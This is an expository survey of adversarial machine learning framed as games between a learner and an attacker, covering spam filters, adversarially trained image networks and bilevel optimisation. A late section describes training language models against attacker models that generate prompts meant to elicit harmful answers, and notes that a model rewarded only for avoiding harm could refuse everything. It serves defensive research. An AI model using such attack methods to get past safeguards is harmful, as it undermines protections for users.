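Naveiro and colleagues applied the method to classification in 2018 and called the result ACRA. It works as follows.

1. The learner trains an ordinary classifier on untampered mail, which gives it P(+), P(−), P(x|+) and P(x|−).
2. It writes down the spammer's decision problem. A spammer with message x chooses the change a that maximises p_a · U_A(+, a) + (1 − p_a) · U_A(−, a). Here p_a is the probability, in the spammer's opinion, that the filter will block the altered message. The two utilities are what the spammer gets if the filter blocks or delivers it, after paying for the change.
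3. The learner doesn't know p_a or the utilities, so it puts a probability distribution on each.
4. It draws K sets of values from these distributions and solves the spammer's problem for each set. The share of simulated spammers who turn x into x′ is q(x→x′).
5. When a message x′ arrives, the learner lists every original that could have led to it, including x′ itself, and replaces P(x′|+) with Σ q(x→x′) P(x|+).

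The learner then blocks the message if the corrected odds of spam exceed the same threshold as in the 2004 model.

In an example based on the sales pitch from that model, half of all mail is spam. Before anyone adapts, the plain pitch makes up 8% of spam and 0.5% of legitimate mail, while the version with "syntax" added makes up 0.1% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail. The table shows five simulated spammers with invented values, who earn nothing from a blocked message. A spammer's gain from adding the word is the value of a delivered message times the amount by which the spammer believes the word lowers the chance of a block, minus the cost of adding it.

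| Spammer | Value of delivery | Cost of the word | Believed chance of a block, plain | Believed chance of a block, disguised | Gain from disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 | 95% | 85% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 97% | 90% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 92% | 88% | −0.6 |
| 4 | 30 | 2 | 96% | 86% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 90% | 96% | −2.2 |

Three of the five sampled spammers add the word, so q is 0.6. (Naveiro and colleagues sampled 1,000.) The disguised pitch now makes up 0.1 + 0.6 × 8 = 4.9% of spam, and the odds that it is spam are 4.9 to 1. The plain pitch makes up 0.4 × 8 = 3.2% of spam, for odds of 6.4 to 1. Suppose the learner gains 1 for a correct decision, loses 1 for missing spam and loses 2 for blocking a legitimate message. It then blocks any message whose odds of being spam exceed 1.5 to 1, which includes both versions.

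In the 2004 model, every q is either 0 or 1. If q is 1, the learner delivers the plain pitch, even from a spammer who never adapted. When the model includes uncertainty, the learner blocks the plain pitch as long as it estimates that more than about 9% of spammers would still send it. Doing so also blocks the 0.5% of legitimate mail that looks like the plain pitch.

Hedging can also backfire. If the loss from blocking a legitimate message is 10, the threshold rises to 5.5, and the learner with q = 0.6 blocks the plain pitch but delivers the disguised one.

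The main difference from a Bayesian game is that the distributions are the learner's alone, and spammers needn't share them or know about them. In a Bayesian equilibrium, every type of adversary also predicts the learner's strategy correctly. Here, the simulated spammers may be wrong about the filter. Spammer 5 expects it to be stricter with the disguised pitch, while the others expect the opposite.

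The two approaches are more similar when the adversary sees the learner's choice before acting. The learner then predicts the adversary's reply to each possible choice, averages the outcomes over its distribution of adversaries, and picks the choice with the best average. This is also how the learner finds the best commitment under a prior in the regression game.

### Where the guessing stops

The spammer's utilities are easier for the learner to guess than the spammer's belief about the filter. Naveiro and colleagues model the utilities with gamma distributions, which a modeller can set from an average and a spread. The belief, however, depends on what the spammer thinks the learner will do, which depends on what the spammer thinks the learner expects from spammers, and so on.

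In the game of the Word and Broad filters, this chain of reasoning follows the cycle of best responses and never settles on an answer. Each further level changes the answer without making it more reliable. Game theorists call this kind of reasoning level-k thinking, where k is the number of levels.

Naveiro and colleagues' rule is to continue as long as the learner has information about the next level. After that, the learner uses a non-informative distribution, which favours no particular answer.

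Their spam filter stops at the first level, with a shortcut. The learner assumes that a spammer's estimate of the chance of a block will be somewhere around

r = S / (S + L).

Here L is the probability that a message is legitimate and looks like x′. S is the probability that it is spam and either looks like x′ already or would if one word were added. If no other originals matter, r is 8/8.5 = 94% for the plain pitch and 8.1/9.1 = 89% for the disguised one, which are the average beliefs in the table above. The learner draws each simulated spammer's belief from a beta distribution centred on r. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how widely the beliefs spread.

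The formula counts every possible original in full, as though every spammer who could have sent x′ had sent it. It is therefore a guess about how the filter looks from outside, and the finished filter can behave differently.

Another way to handle the regress is to consider several levels of reasoning at once. Rios Insua and colleagues describe a player in a repeated game who assigns a prior probability to each of several models of the opponent. After each round, the player raises the probability of the model that accounts for the opponent's action. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026), which is about routing a convoy through a city during an insurgency, mentions mirror equilibrium as an alternative to level-k thinking when the opponent also has to learn. Roughly, the planner looks for a consistent solution between itself and its model of the opponent.

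### Tests on spam

Naveiro and colleagues tested ACRA on Spambase, where 39% of the emails are spam, using 54 yes-or-no word features. They trained on three quarters of the emails and tested on the rest. The simulated spammer could add one word, which reduced its utility by 0.5. Its utility was 5 for a delivered message and −5 for a blocked one. The simulation gave the spammer the exact value of r. The table shows average results when all of the learner's errors are penalized equally.

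| Filter | Accuracy | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, no attack | 88.6% | 6.8% | 19% |
| Naive Bayes, attack | 76.1% | 6.8% | 50% |
| ACRA, attack | 91.9% | 1.9% | 17.7% |
| ACRA on half the originals, attack | 90.5% | 2.7% | 19.9% |
| ACRA on a tenth of the originals, attack | 84.1% | 1.6% | 37.0% |

(The published tables print 0.680 for the share of legitimate mail that naive Bayes blocks. Only 0.068 fits the accuracies beside it.)

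ACRA was more accurate on attacked mail than naive Bayes was on untampered mail, mostly because it blocked less legitimate mail, as the 2004 filter had done. The method can allow for spammers who don't adapt, but with these distributions it hardly does, so the old weakness against plain spam may remain. Naveiro and colleagues report ACRA's results only on attacked mail.

They also compared ACRA with a version of it in which the learner assumes an exact value for the spammer's belief about the filter, as it would under common knowledge. They call this version the game-theoretic solution, though it isn't the algorithm of Dalvi and colleagues. They then gave the spammer beliefs that differed at random from the assumed value. When the differences were small, the two filters did about equally well, unless ACRA assumed a lot of uncertainty, in which case it was less accurate. When the differences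 were large, ACRA did better. Its accuracy stayed above 89% when the spammer's beliefs came from the kind of distribution that the learner had assumed, and above 87% when the researchers added uniform noise instead.

These results support the claim that a learner should allow for error in its model of the spammer. But the test used random errors and varied only the beliefs. A spammer who had studied the filter would deviate from the forecast in whatever direction hurt the learner most.

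In a further test, the spammer could add two words, and ACRA sampled half of the possible original messages. ACRA's accuracy on Spambase was 90.4%, compared with 72.4% for naive Bayes. The figures were 82.4% and 53.4% on mail from the energy company Enron, and 95.8% and 80.0% on Ling-Spam. Naive Bayes missed all the spam in the Enron and Ling-Spam collections. A filter that delivered everything would have scored about 83% on Ling-Spam.

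### What the simulation costs

Classifying one message takes time proportional to the number of simulated spammers (K) times the number of possible originals times the time needed to solve one spammer's decision problem. Suppose a message contains 10 of the 54 words. If spammers can add at most one word, the message has 11 possible originals, and with K = 1,000 the learner solves 11,000 decision problems, each with about 45 options. If they can add up to two, there are 56 possible originals. With no limit there are 1,024, and the learner solves about a million problems.

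Naveiro and colleagues reduce this work by sampling the originals, choosing common spam messages more often than rare ones. They also stop early once the estimate is two standard deviations above the blocking threshold. Sampling half the originals halved the time for the typical message. The average speed-up was higher, at 5.3 times, because some messages needed only a few samples. In a separate test without early stopping, splitting the work across 16 processor cores gave a typical speed-up of 4.5 times.

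### Beyond naive Bayes

ACRA requires P(x|+) and P(x|−), the probabilities of a whole message given each class. Naive Bayes supplies these, but many better classifiers estimate only the probability of a class given the features. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) extended ACRA to such classifiers and to more than two classes.

In the notation of the thesis *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), a learner unaware of the adversary uses P(y | X = x′), the probability of class y if the original item was x′. An aware learner instead uses P(y | X′ = x′), the probability of class y if x′ is the item received after a possible attack.

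Gallego and colleagues estimate the second probability by working backwards from the item x′ to its possible originals. The learner draws an item from a model of the untampered data, draws a class for it, and lets a simulated attacker alter it if the class is malicious. The learner keeps the original only if the result matches x′. After collecting enough originals, it runs the ordinary classifier on them and averages the class probabilities. Exact matches are rare when items have many features, so the learner also accepts near matches on the most informative features. Requiring a closer match improves accuracy but takes longer.

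They tested the new method on software files with 76 yes-or-no features, which the classifier had to sort into trojans, adware, viruses and harmless programs. Half of the files were malware. An ordinary classifier got 68% right. When the attacker could change one feature of each malicious file, its accuracy fell to 52%, while the new method got 66% right.

A simpler defence, which treated every file one change away from x′ as an equally likely original, also scored 52%. The gain therefore came from modelling what the attacker wanted, not from simply allowing for some alteration. But the learner's distributions were narrow and centred on the attacker's true values, so the test measures the method only when the learner's guesses are right on average.

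For images, even this sampling is too slow. Gallego and colleagues instead simulate attacks while training a neural network, randomly varying the attacks' strength and number of steps. This avoids having to work out which image an altered one came from, which is much harder than predicting how an attacker would alter a known image. In tests on handwritten digits with two kinds of attack, this training made the network more robust than training on attacks without the random variation.

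*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) brings the two approaches together by treating the adversary as a random channel that alters items. A reactive defence tries to undo the alteration when an item arrives, and a proactive defence prepares the model during training. The paper includes proofs that two well-known defences are limiting cases of the framework: adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked items, and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an item and combines the answers. In its experiments, the proactive defence gave better accuracy and probability estimates when the model allowed for uncertainty about the attack.

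Similar methods have appeared outside classification. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) models a defender who places protections in a network against attackers who may be wrong about how many protections there are and where. The defender randomly samples possible attacker beliefs, works out each attacker's best route, and chooses the placement that gives attackers the least success on average. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* reports an advantage in the convoy study for a traveller who uses adversarial risk analysis.

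### Are the distributions just guesses?

Rios Insua and colleagues argue that game models require the same judgements as adversarial risk analysis, but with those judgements taken as certain. This is their reply to the objection that adversarial risk analysis replaces one unknown number with a whole distribution of them. They cite work by Ekin and colleagues, which found that solutions based on single estimates of an opponent's preferences and beliefs can be unstable, while solutions that allow for uncertainty tend to be more robust.

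That is a good argument against false precision, but it doesn't help a learner whose distributions leave out the real adversary, as happens when a prior covers the wrong types. A wider distribution reduces this risk but loses some accuracy, as the ACRA tests showed.

Defenders could also use evidence from past attacks to improve their guesses about the attacker. *SHERLOC* (2026) starts from the view that defenders almost never know an attacker's beliefs, aims or abilities, and reliably know only the inputs their model receives. It examines how much about the attacker can be inferred from those inputs, and uses the resulting estimates to train a defence for that attacker.

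In repeated play, the learner can also learn from its opponent's past moves. Rios Insua and colleagues illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way and both do badly if neither does. Two players who ignored each other's presence learned poorly, but a player who forecast its opponent's moves from their past frequencies reached the equilibrium it preferred. Spammers are harder to learn about because they can change their methods once a provider has worked them out. The ACRA experiments had only one round, so they did not test learning over repeated play.

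### An adversary who works out the method

An adversary can also exploit a learner that is outside equilibrium. Suppose the learner's simulation predicts that 40% of spammers will disguise their messages. The expected loss is then 3 with the Word filter and 3.4 with the Broad filter, so the learner runs Word. A spammer who can repeat the calculation knows this and always disguises their messages, which raises the learner's loss to 6. With Broad, the loss would have been at most 4.

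The natural response is to include such spammers in the simulation. If a share e of spammers know which filter is running and the rest behave as before, the loss is 3 + 3e with Word and 3.4 − 0.4e with Broad. The learner should therefore switch to Broad once it thinks more than about 12% of spammers know which filter is running.

This reply works only if the learner considers how informed spammers would respond to each filter it might deploy. The general method of Rios Insua and colleagues does this when the adversary sees the learner's choice. ACRA instead forecasts attacks from beliefs centred on r and then makes the best decision about each message, without accounting for how spammers would respond to the resulting filter. Naveiro and colleagues describe their simulated spammer as a worst case because it knows r, but a spammer who could test the finished filter would know more.

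Researchers elsewhere in the field expect defences to face that kind of attacker. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), for example, considers an adversary who knows everything about a detector's design except a fixed string of secret bits. The adversary puts a prior on those bits and uses it to plan the attack, much as the learner plans with a prior in adversarial risk analysis.

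## 2017 to 2026: training neural networks against an adversary

Most research on attacks against neural networks assumes a worst-case adversary who knows everything about the model. By 2013, researchers had found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify it. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the learner trains the network on inputs altered to fool it.

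### The learner commits to its weights

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this defence as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x is an input whose true class is y, L is the loss, and S is the set of changes the adversary may make. For images, S usually contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than ε. A common limit is 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a pixel at 0.50 can move to anywhere between about 0.469 and 0.531. The learner commits to θ, and the adversary then picks, for each input, the change δ in S that maximizes the loss.

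Such small changes matter because they add up. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so if a linear classifier gives each one a weight of size 0.01, changing every value by 8/255 can lower the classifier's score by 0.96.

No formula gives the worst change for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack calculates how the loss responds to each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit. After several steps, the learner adjusts its weights as if the altered image were an ordinary training example.

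The learner can hold the attack fixed during this adjustment because the game is zero-sum. If a small shift in the attack could raise the loss, the adversary would already have made it. Small shifts in the attack therefore have no first-order effect on the loss, so the learner doesn't have to calculate how the adversary's reply depends on θ.

This argument requires the attack to find the true worst case, but PGD may stop at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of five images and found that the final losses for each image were close together. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though they could not rule out rare changes to an image that would raise the loss much more.

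### Three assumptions in the formula

The adversary gains exactly what the learner loses, whichever wrong class the network chooses, and it alters every kind of input. Some attackers have narrower aims, such as a forger who needs a network to read one particular number on a cheque.

The adversary also knows the network's weights, which it needs to calculate gradients. In the 2017 experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, the best network classified 46% of images correctly against an adversary that knew the weights, and more than 64% against attacks prepared without access to the network.

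Finally, a hard limit replaces the transformation cost. Changes up to 8/255 carry no penalty and larger ones are impossible, much as the adversary of Globerson and Roweis could delete at most K words. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) also studies an adversary with a limit shared across images, who can leave some images alone and alter others by more than ε as long as the average change stays within ε. Under suitable conditions, this shared limit is equivalent to a penalty for each unit of change.

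One network classified 84.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 55.5% when an adversary could alter each image by at most 8/255, and to 12.9% when the 8/255 limit applied only to the average alteration across images. A network that looks fairly robust under a per-image limit may therefore do badly against an adversary who concentrates on the easiest targets.

### The trained network as a Stackelberg strategy

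Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, proved that this game has a Stackelberg equilibrium and that the leader's network in it solves the adversarial training problem. The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The network has a fixed structure, such as a given depth and width.
- Every weight lies between −E and E for some finite E.
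- The loss is a continuous function of the network's output, and the output is a continuous function of the weights and the input.
- The adversary can change each input by at most ε.

The bound on the weights ensures that a best network exists. Without it, a network that classified every attacked input correctly could keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by scaling up its last layer, and would never reach a minimum. (Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class.)

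The theorem does not show that training will find the equilibrium. The learner's problem is not convex, and PGD only approximates the adversary's reply.

The learner's objective also includes only attacked inputs. Gao and colleagues trained a small network and then retrained it on unaltered images, keeping the weights within 3% of their earlier values. Its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 72.2% to 75.4%, while its accuracy under attack stayed at about 40.1%. That gain would matter to a provider that expects mostly unaltered inputs.

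Although the game is zero-sum, the order of play matters if the learner must commit to a single network. In an example from the paper, with one number filled in, the learner has two networks and the adversary has two attacks. The learner's losses are below, and negative numbers are gains.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Network 1** | 0 | −0.5 |
| **Network 2** | −1 | 0 |

If the learner moves first, the adversary can make the learner's loss 0 whichever network it chooses. If the adversary moves first, it chooses the second attack and the learner's loss is −0.5. If both move at the same time and randomise, the learner's expected loss is −1/3. By von Neumann's theorem, a learner that moves first could also get an expected loss of −1/3 if it committed to a probability for each network and kept the draw secret.

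### Drawing a network at random

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that the game it studies has no equilibrium without randomisation, and that some randomised classifier beats any fixed one in the worst case. The paper assumes that the attacker does not randomise. Meunier and colleagues later let both players randomise and gave the first algorithms for learning a mixture of classifiers that comes close to the best possible result.

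Suppose a learner has three networks, and for a given image each allowed change fools at most one of them. If the learner always uses the same network, the attacker picks a change that fools it. If the learner instead picks one of the three at random for each image, any change works at most a third of the time. Randomising doesn't help if some change fools all three.

*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) describes many existing algorithms for finding mixed equilibria as impractical or infeasible for the adversarial example game. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) points out that some attack algorithms can miss a harmful change to an input even when one exists, so tests that use them can overestimate the robustness of a random mixture of networks. However, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*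 (2023) proves that a random mixture is never less robust than its worst member, a guarantee that averaging the networks' outputs does not provide.

A user may also want the same input to get the same answer every time, especially for critical decisions. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) achieves this by having the learner make its random draws in advance and then always take a majority vote among the resulting classifiers. With enough draws, the fixed classifier's loss under attack is closely related to that of the randomised one. In the example with three networks, a majority vote would classify the image correctly whatever the attacker did, because at least two networks would always be right.

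### A larger loss is not always an error

A learner's goal is to make few errors, but the number of errors jumps as the weights change and so has no useful gradient. Learners therefore minimise a smooth loss that is an upper bound on the error. Cross-entropy is such a bound if its logarithms are to base 2, because a network that misclassifies an input gives the true class a probability of at most 1/2, and so has a loss of at least 1 on that input.

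Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that replacing classification error with a surrogate loss that upper-bounds it is sound for the learner but not for the adversary. The learner limits the number of possible errors by lowering the bound, but the adversary can raise the bound without causing any errors.

Their example, with numbers filled in for ten classes, compares two changes to the same image. After the first change, the network gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. After the second, it gives the true class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. Only the second change causes an error, but cross-entropy is higher after the first (3.18, against 1.03 after the second). An adversary that maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first change and does not cause an error.

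Robey and colleagues therefore give the players separate objectives. If f_j is the network's score for class j, the game becomes a bilevel programme:

- learner: minimise E[ℓ(f(x + η\*), y)] over θ
- adversary: choose η\* to maximise the largest value of f_j(x + η) − f_y(x + η) over all wrong classes j, with ‖η‖ ≤ ε

The learner's loss ℓ is still cross-entropy. The adversary maximises the margin loss, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the true class's score. A positive margin loss means an error, so an adversary that finds the maximum will cause an error whenever one is possible. To search for the maximum, the adversary runs a separate attack towards each wrong class and keeps the result with the highest margin loss.

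With two classes, as in a spam filter, cross-entropy rises exactly when the margin loss does, so an adversary that maximizes either one chooses the same change. The objection to the usual adversary therefore matters only with three or more classes.

Robey and colleagues tested their method, BETA-AT, on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. They were particularly interested in robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks during training and then falls. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly. "Best" is the network version that did best on held-out images during training, "last" is the version at the end of training, and APGD is a refined form of PGD.

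| Training method | Unaltered, best | PGD, best | PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 10 steps | 83.7 | 46.7 | 39.9 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.4 | 45.7 | 45.4 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.1 | 50.0 | 48.7 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

The new method hardly overfits. Overfitting lowers the standard method's score by 6.8 percentage points under PGD but only 1.7 under APGD. After training with 10 steps, the best versions from both methods score about the same, so the new method offers little benefit if training stops at the right time. With ten classes, it also needs nine gradient calculations per step, one for each wrong class, while the standard method needs one.

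As an attack, BETA came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on nine published networks. BETA used 30 steps and one restart, while AutoAttack used 100 steps and five restarts. But a targeted version of APGD, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, did at least as well as BETA on all nine networks with the same 30 steps. Attack designers had therefore already found a good alternative to maximising cross-entropy.

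The training algorithm, as written, also holds the altered image fixed while it updates the weights. Doing so is justified in the zero-sum game, but here the players have different objectives, so a change in the attack can have a first-order effect on the learner's loss. Robey's later thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), leaves the algorithm's convergence to future work and suggests trying more advanced bilevel methods.

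### The learner's loss can mislead too

Improving the adversary's objective doesn't fix the learner's. Le and colleagues proved that the only loss that always ranks classifiers in the same order as their error rates under attack is the error itself, up to rescaling and adding a constant for each class. With cross-entropy, a classifier that an adversary can almost always fool may have a lower worst-case loss than one it can never fool.

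Suppose there are two classes. Under the worst attack, network A gives the true class a probability of 0.501 on every image, so it makes no errors, and its average loss is 0.997. Network B gives the true class a probability of 0.499 on nine images out of ten and 0.99 on the tenth, so it gets 90% of the images wrong, but its average loss is only 0.90. With two classes, the example also applies to the game of Robey and colleagues. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which, under their attacks, the one with lower cross-entropy had the higher error.

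The same problem affects Gao and colleagues' further claim that adversarial training with the margin loss gives the highest possible accuracy under attack. They correctly show that maximising the margin loss serves the adversary, but then seem to assume, without proof, that the network with the lowest average margin loss also makes the fewest errors. A network with worst-case margin losses of −10 and 1 on two images has an average of −4.5, but it misclassifies the second image because the loss there is positive. Another network with losses of −1 on both images has a higher average but makes no errors.

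Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, gives a more reassuring result for learners that come close to the lowest possible loss. If the data have a continuous distribution and the most robust classifier is essentially unique, a learner that does this with a typical convex loss also comes close to the lowest possible error. No convex loss guarantees this for every distribution, but the known failures are unusual, such as two classes spread evenly over exactly the same ball of radius ε. The result doesn't contradict Le and colleagues, whose examples compare classifiers that may both be far from the best possible. It also assumes the learner can choose any classifier, whereas a real learner has a fixed network and may not train it to the optimum.

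Recent experiments have not settled whether the zero-sum formula causes robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) still treats overfitting as a problem of adversarial training and explains it by the features that networks learn for different classes. The overfitting was more severe when the adversary could make larger changes. *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2025) reports that bilevel methods generally did better than standard adversarial training, but their algorithms differed from BETA-AT. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) still uses the zero-sum formula, with cross-entropy for both players, and treats the attack as an outside routine that returns an approximate best response.

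### Language models and attackers that learn

Since 2025, researchers have also used two-player games to train language models. The learner is a model that should answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. The adversary is another model, or the same model in a second role, that writes prompts meant to draw out a harmful answer. Reward functions score the results, and each side becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Earlier work usually trained only the adversary, against a fixed model.

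In each exchange, the attacker moves first by sending a prompt, which the learner sees before replying. *MAGIC* (2026) builds this order into training. The learner trains against a frozen attacker and moves towards its best response to each prompt. The attacker then trains using the learner's replies to its prompts, so it accounts for how the learner reacts. This makes the attacker the leader, whereas the learner leads in adversarial training for images.

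A developer fixes a language model's weights before real attackers write their prompts, so Brückner and Scheffer's objection to letting the adversary lead still applies to those weights. If the model had a best response to every possible prompt, the order of moves would not matter. In practice, it learns from the prompts its training partner produces, and a real attacker may find others.

The games also differ in whether one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) presents Self-RedTeam, a zero-sum game in which one model plays both attacker and defender. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses two separate models with their own rewards, so the game is general-sum unless one reward is the negative of the other. Training also penalises both models for moving away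 from their original behaviour. For the attacker, this penalty is somewhat like a transformation cost, but it applies to how the model writes prompts in general rather than to the change in any one prompt.

A learner rewarded only for avoiding harmful answers could refuse everything. The non-cooperative game therefore includes ordinary requests that the learner should answer helpfully, and *MAGIC* trains on equal numbers of harmful and ordinary requests. The learner sees the text of a request but has to judge whether it is harmful. The attacker learns about the learner from the scores of the learner's replies, so unlike PGD it does not need the learner's gradients.

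An attacker whose prompts all fail gets little information about how to improve them. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) therefore first trains the attacker alone, in stages, to keep the learner from dominating. *MAGIC* also gives the attacker some initial skill.

Self-RedTeam guarantees in theory that, at a Nash equilibrium, the learner responds safely to any prompt from the attacker. This depends on training reaching an equilibrium, and "safe" means safe according to the reward model, which may be wrong. On 14 safety benchmarks, models trained this way were substantially more robust than models trained on a fixed set of attacks, and they kept their general reasoning and conversational abilities. That comparison supports training against an attacker that adapts, but it doesn't test whether the game should be zero-sum.

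## 2024 to 2026: adversaries with several best replies

The learner in Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 Stackelberg game is pessimistic, but under the assumptions of their Theorem 1 the adversary has only one best reply in terms of features, so an optimistic learner would train the same filter. Since 2024, researchers based mostly at the University of Southampton have proposed models without these assumptions, hoping to describe a hostile adversary more realistically.

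### When a tie matters

A tie between the adversary's best replies matters only if the learner prefers one to another. *A true single–level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (Stein and Zemkoho, 2026) gives an abstract example. A leader divides up to six units between two activities. The follower then has 15 units to spend, minus one for each unit in the leader's first activity and two for each unit in the second. The follower wants to spend as much as it can, but doesn't care how it splits the units between two uses. The split matters to the leader because each unit in the follower's first use lowers the leader's cost by 4, and each unit in the second raises it by 1. The table shows the leader's total cost, where negative numbers are gains.

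| Leader's plan | Follower spends | Cost if the split is friendly | Cost if the split is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six units in the first activity | 9 | −66 | −21 |
| All six units in the second activity | 3 | −60 | −45 |

An optimistic leader chooses the first plan and a pessimistic leader the second. If the follower turns out to be hostile, the optimistic leader gains 21 instead of the 45 that the second plan guarantees.

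Ties like this are harder to find in spam filtering, because both players' losses depend on the same score. With logistic losses, a spam message with score s gives the sender a loss of log(1 + exp(s)) and the learner a loss of log(1 + exp(−s)), which is the sender's loss minus s. If two versions of a single message give the sender the same loss, they have the same score, so the learner's loss is also the same.

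With several messages, a tie between the adversary's best replies can affect the learner's loss. Two messages that each score 0 give the adversary a total loss of 1.39, and so do two messages that score 1 and −2.58. The learner's loss is 1.39 for the first pair and 2.97 for the second. If both pairs were best replies, a hostile adversary would choose the second.

### An adversary that generates its own spam

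In 2024, David Benfield and four co-authors proposed a filter that does not assume the adversary's problem is convex or has a single best reply. Their adversary sets the parameters of a generator that writes new messages, rather than altering existing ones. Each new message is a list of yes-or-no features that record which words occur.

For every word in every message, the learner draws a random number z between 0 and 1 in advance and then keeps it fixed. The generator turns z into the value of the feature:

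t(z, α, β) = [tanh(α(z − β)) + 1] / 2

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so t rises from 0 to 1 and passes one half at z = β. A larger α makes the rise steeper. With α = 100 and β = 0.97, a draw of z = 0.5 gives a t of practically 0 and a draw of z = 0.99 gives 0.98, so the word occurs in about 3% of messages. The solution method requires usable slopes, which a sudden jump from 0 to 1 lacks, although such a jump would describe a yes-or-no feature exactly.

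The adversary chooses an α and a β for each word. If θ stands for all of these parameters and G(zᵢ, θ) for the generated message i, the costs are

- learner: F(w, θ) = Σ L(w·xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ L(w·G(zᵢ, θ), γᵢ)
- adversary: f(w, θ) = Σ ℓ(w·G(zᵢ, θ), γᵢ)

The learner's first sum covers the real training messages, which nobody alters, and its second covers the generated ones, whose true classes are γᵢ. In the tests, L is the logistic loss with a penalty on large weights, and ℓ is the same loss with the classes swapped. The learner solves

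min over w, max over θ in S(w), of F(w, θ)

where S(w) contains every θ that minimises f(w, θ).

This adversary knows every weight in the filter. The model includes no transformation cost, so the adversary can change its data without penalty and need not preserve a sales pitch. When several replies are equally good for the adversary, it chooses among them as if it knew the learner's loss, although a learner can assume this out of caution without believing it. The learner knows the adversary's loss function exactly.

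### From two levels to one set of equations

When the adversary's problem is not convex, the equations that usually replace it also admit points that are not solutions. Benfield's group therefore used a value function, φ(w), which is the lowest loss the adversary can achieve against the filter w. A reply θ is one of the adversary's best if and only if

f(w, θ) − φ(w) ≤ 0.

The learner then minimises φₚ(w), the largest value of F(w, θ) among the replies that satisfy this inequality.

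The group proved that, under certain conditions, a locally optimal w and the most harmful of the adversary's best replies to it satisfy two equations for some λ ≥ 0:

- ∇_w F(w, θ) = 0
- ∇_θ F(w, θ) − λ∇_θ f(w, θ) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for a list of slopes. According to the first equation, no small change to the weights would reduce the learner's loss on the current messages. According to the second, the adversary can't make a small change that hurts the learner without also affecting its own loss. Since a θ that is not a best reply could satisfy both, the group added a third equation, ∇_θ f(w, θ) = 0, which every best reply must satisfy. (With this in place, the second equation reduces to ∇_θ F = 0.)

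A filter with 1,000 words has 1,000 weights and 2,000 generator parameters. With one more unknown for λ, that makes 3,001 unknowns in 5,000 equations. A system with more equations than unknowns usually has no exact solution, so the group used the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which looks for values that make the errors as small as possible. If Φ lists the errors in all the equations and J lists how each error responds to each unknown, every step d solves

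(JᵀJ + ηI)d = −JᵀΦ.

With η = 0, the method treats the equations as linear and moves to the point that fits them best. A larger η shortens the step, which is safer when the equations are nonlinear. The group started with η = 0.001 and divided it by 10 whenever progress was slow. The errors fell below the chosen tolerance in all the tests.

Even an exact solution would not necessarily be the best filter, because the equations are only necessary conditions. When the theorem applies, any local optimum satisfies them, but other points can too.

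The theorem also seems to apply to very few smooth games. It requires a reply's distance from the nearest best reply to be at most a fixed multiple of the extra loss it causes the adversary. Near the bottom of a smooth curve, however, the extra loss shrinks with the square of the distance. In the earlier example of a message with one feature, the sender lowers the feature to 1 − w/4, and the learner gets the highest score with w = 2. A sender who misses the best reply by 0.01 has an extra loss of 0.0002, so the multiple must be at least 50. For a miss of 0.001 it must be at least 500, and no fixed multiple is large enough for every miss.

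In that example, the equations fail at the learner's best commitment. At w = 2 the altered feature is 0.5, so a larger weight would raise the score if the message stayed the same, and the first equation does not hold. That equation leaves out the sender's response to a change in the weights, which a learner that moves first should consider. Benfield's group also pointed out that a Nash equilibrium of their min-max problem would have to satisfy the first two equations.

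### Does this adversary have a best reply?

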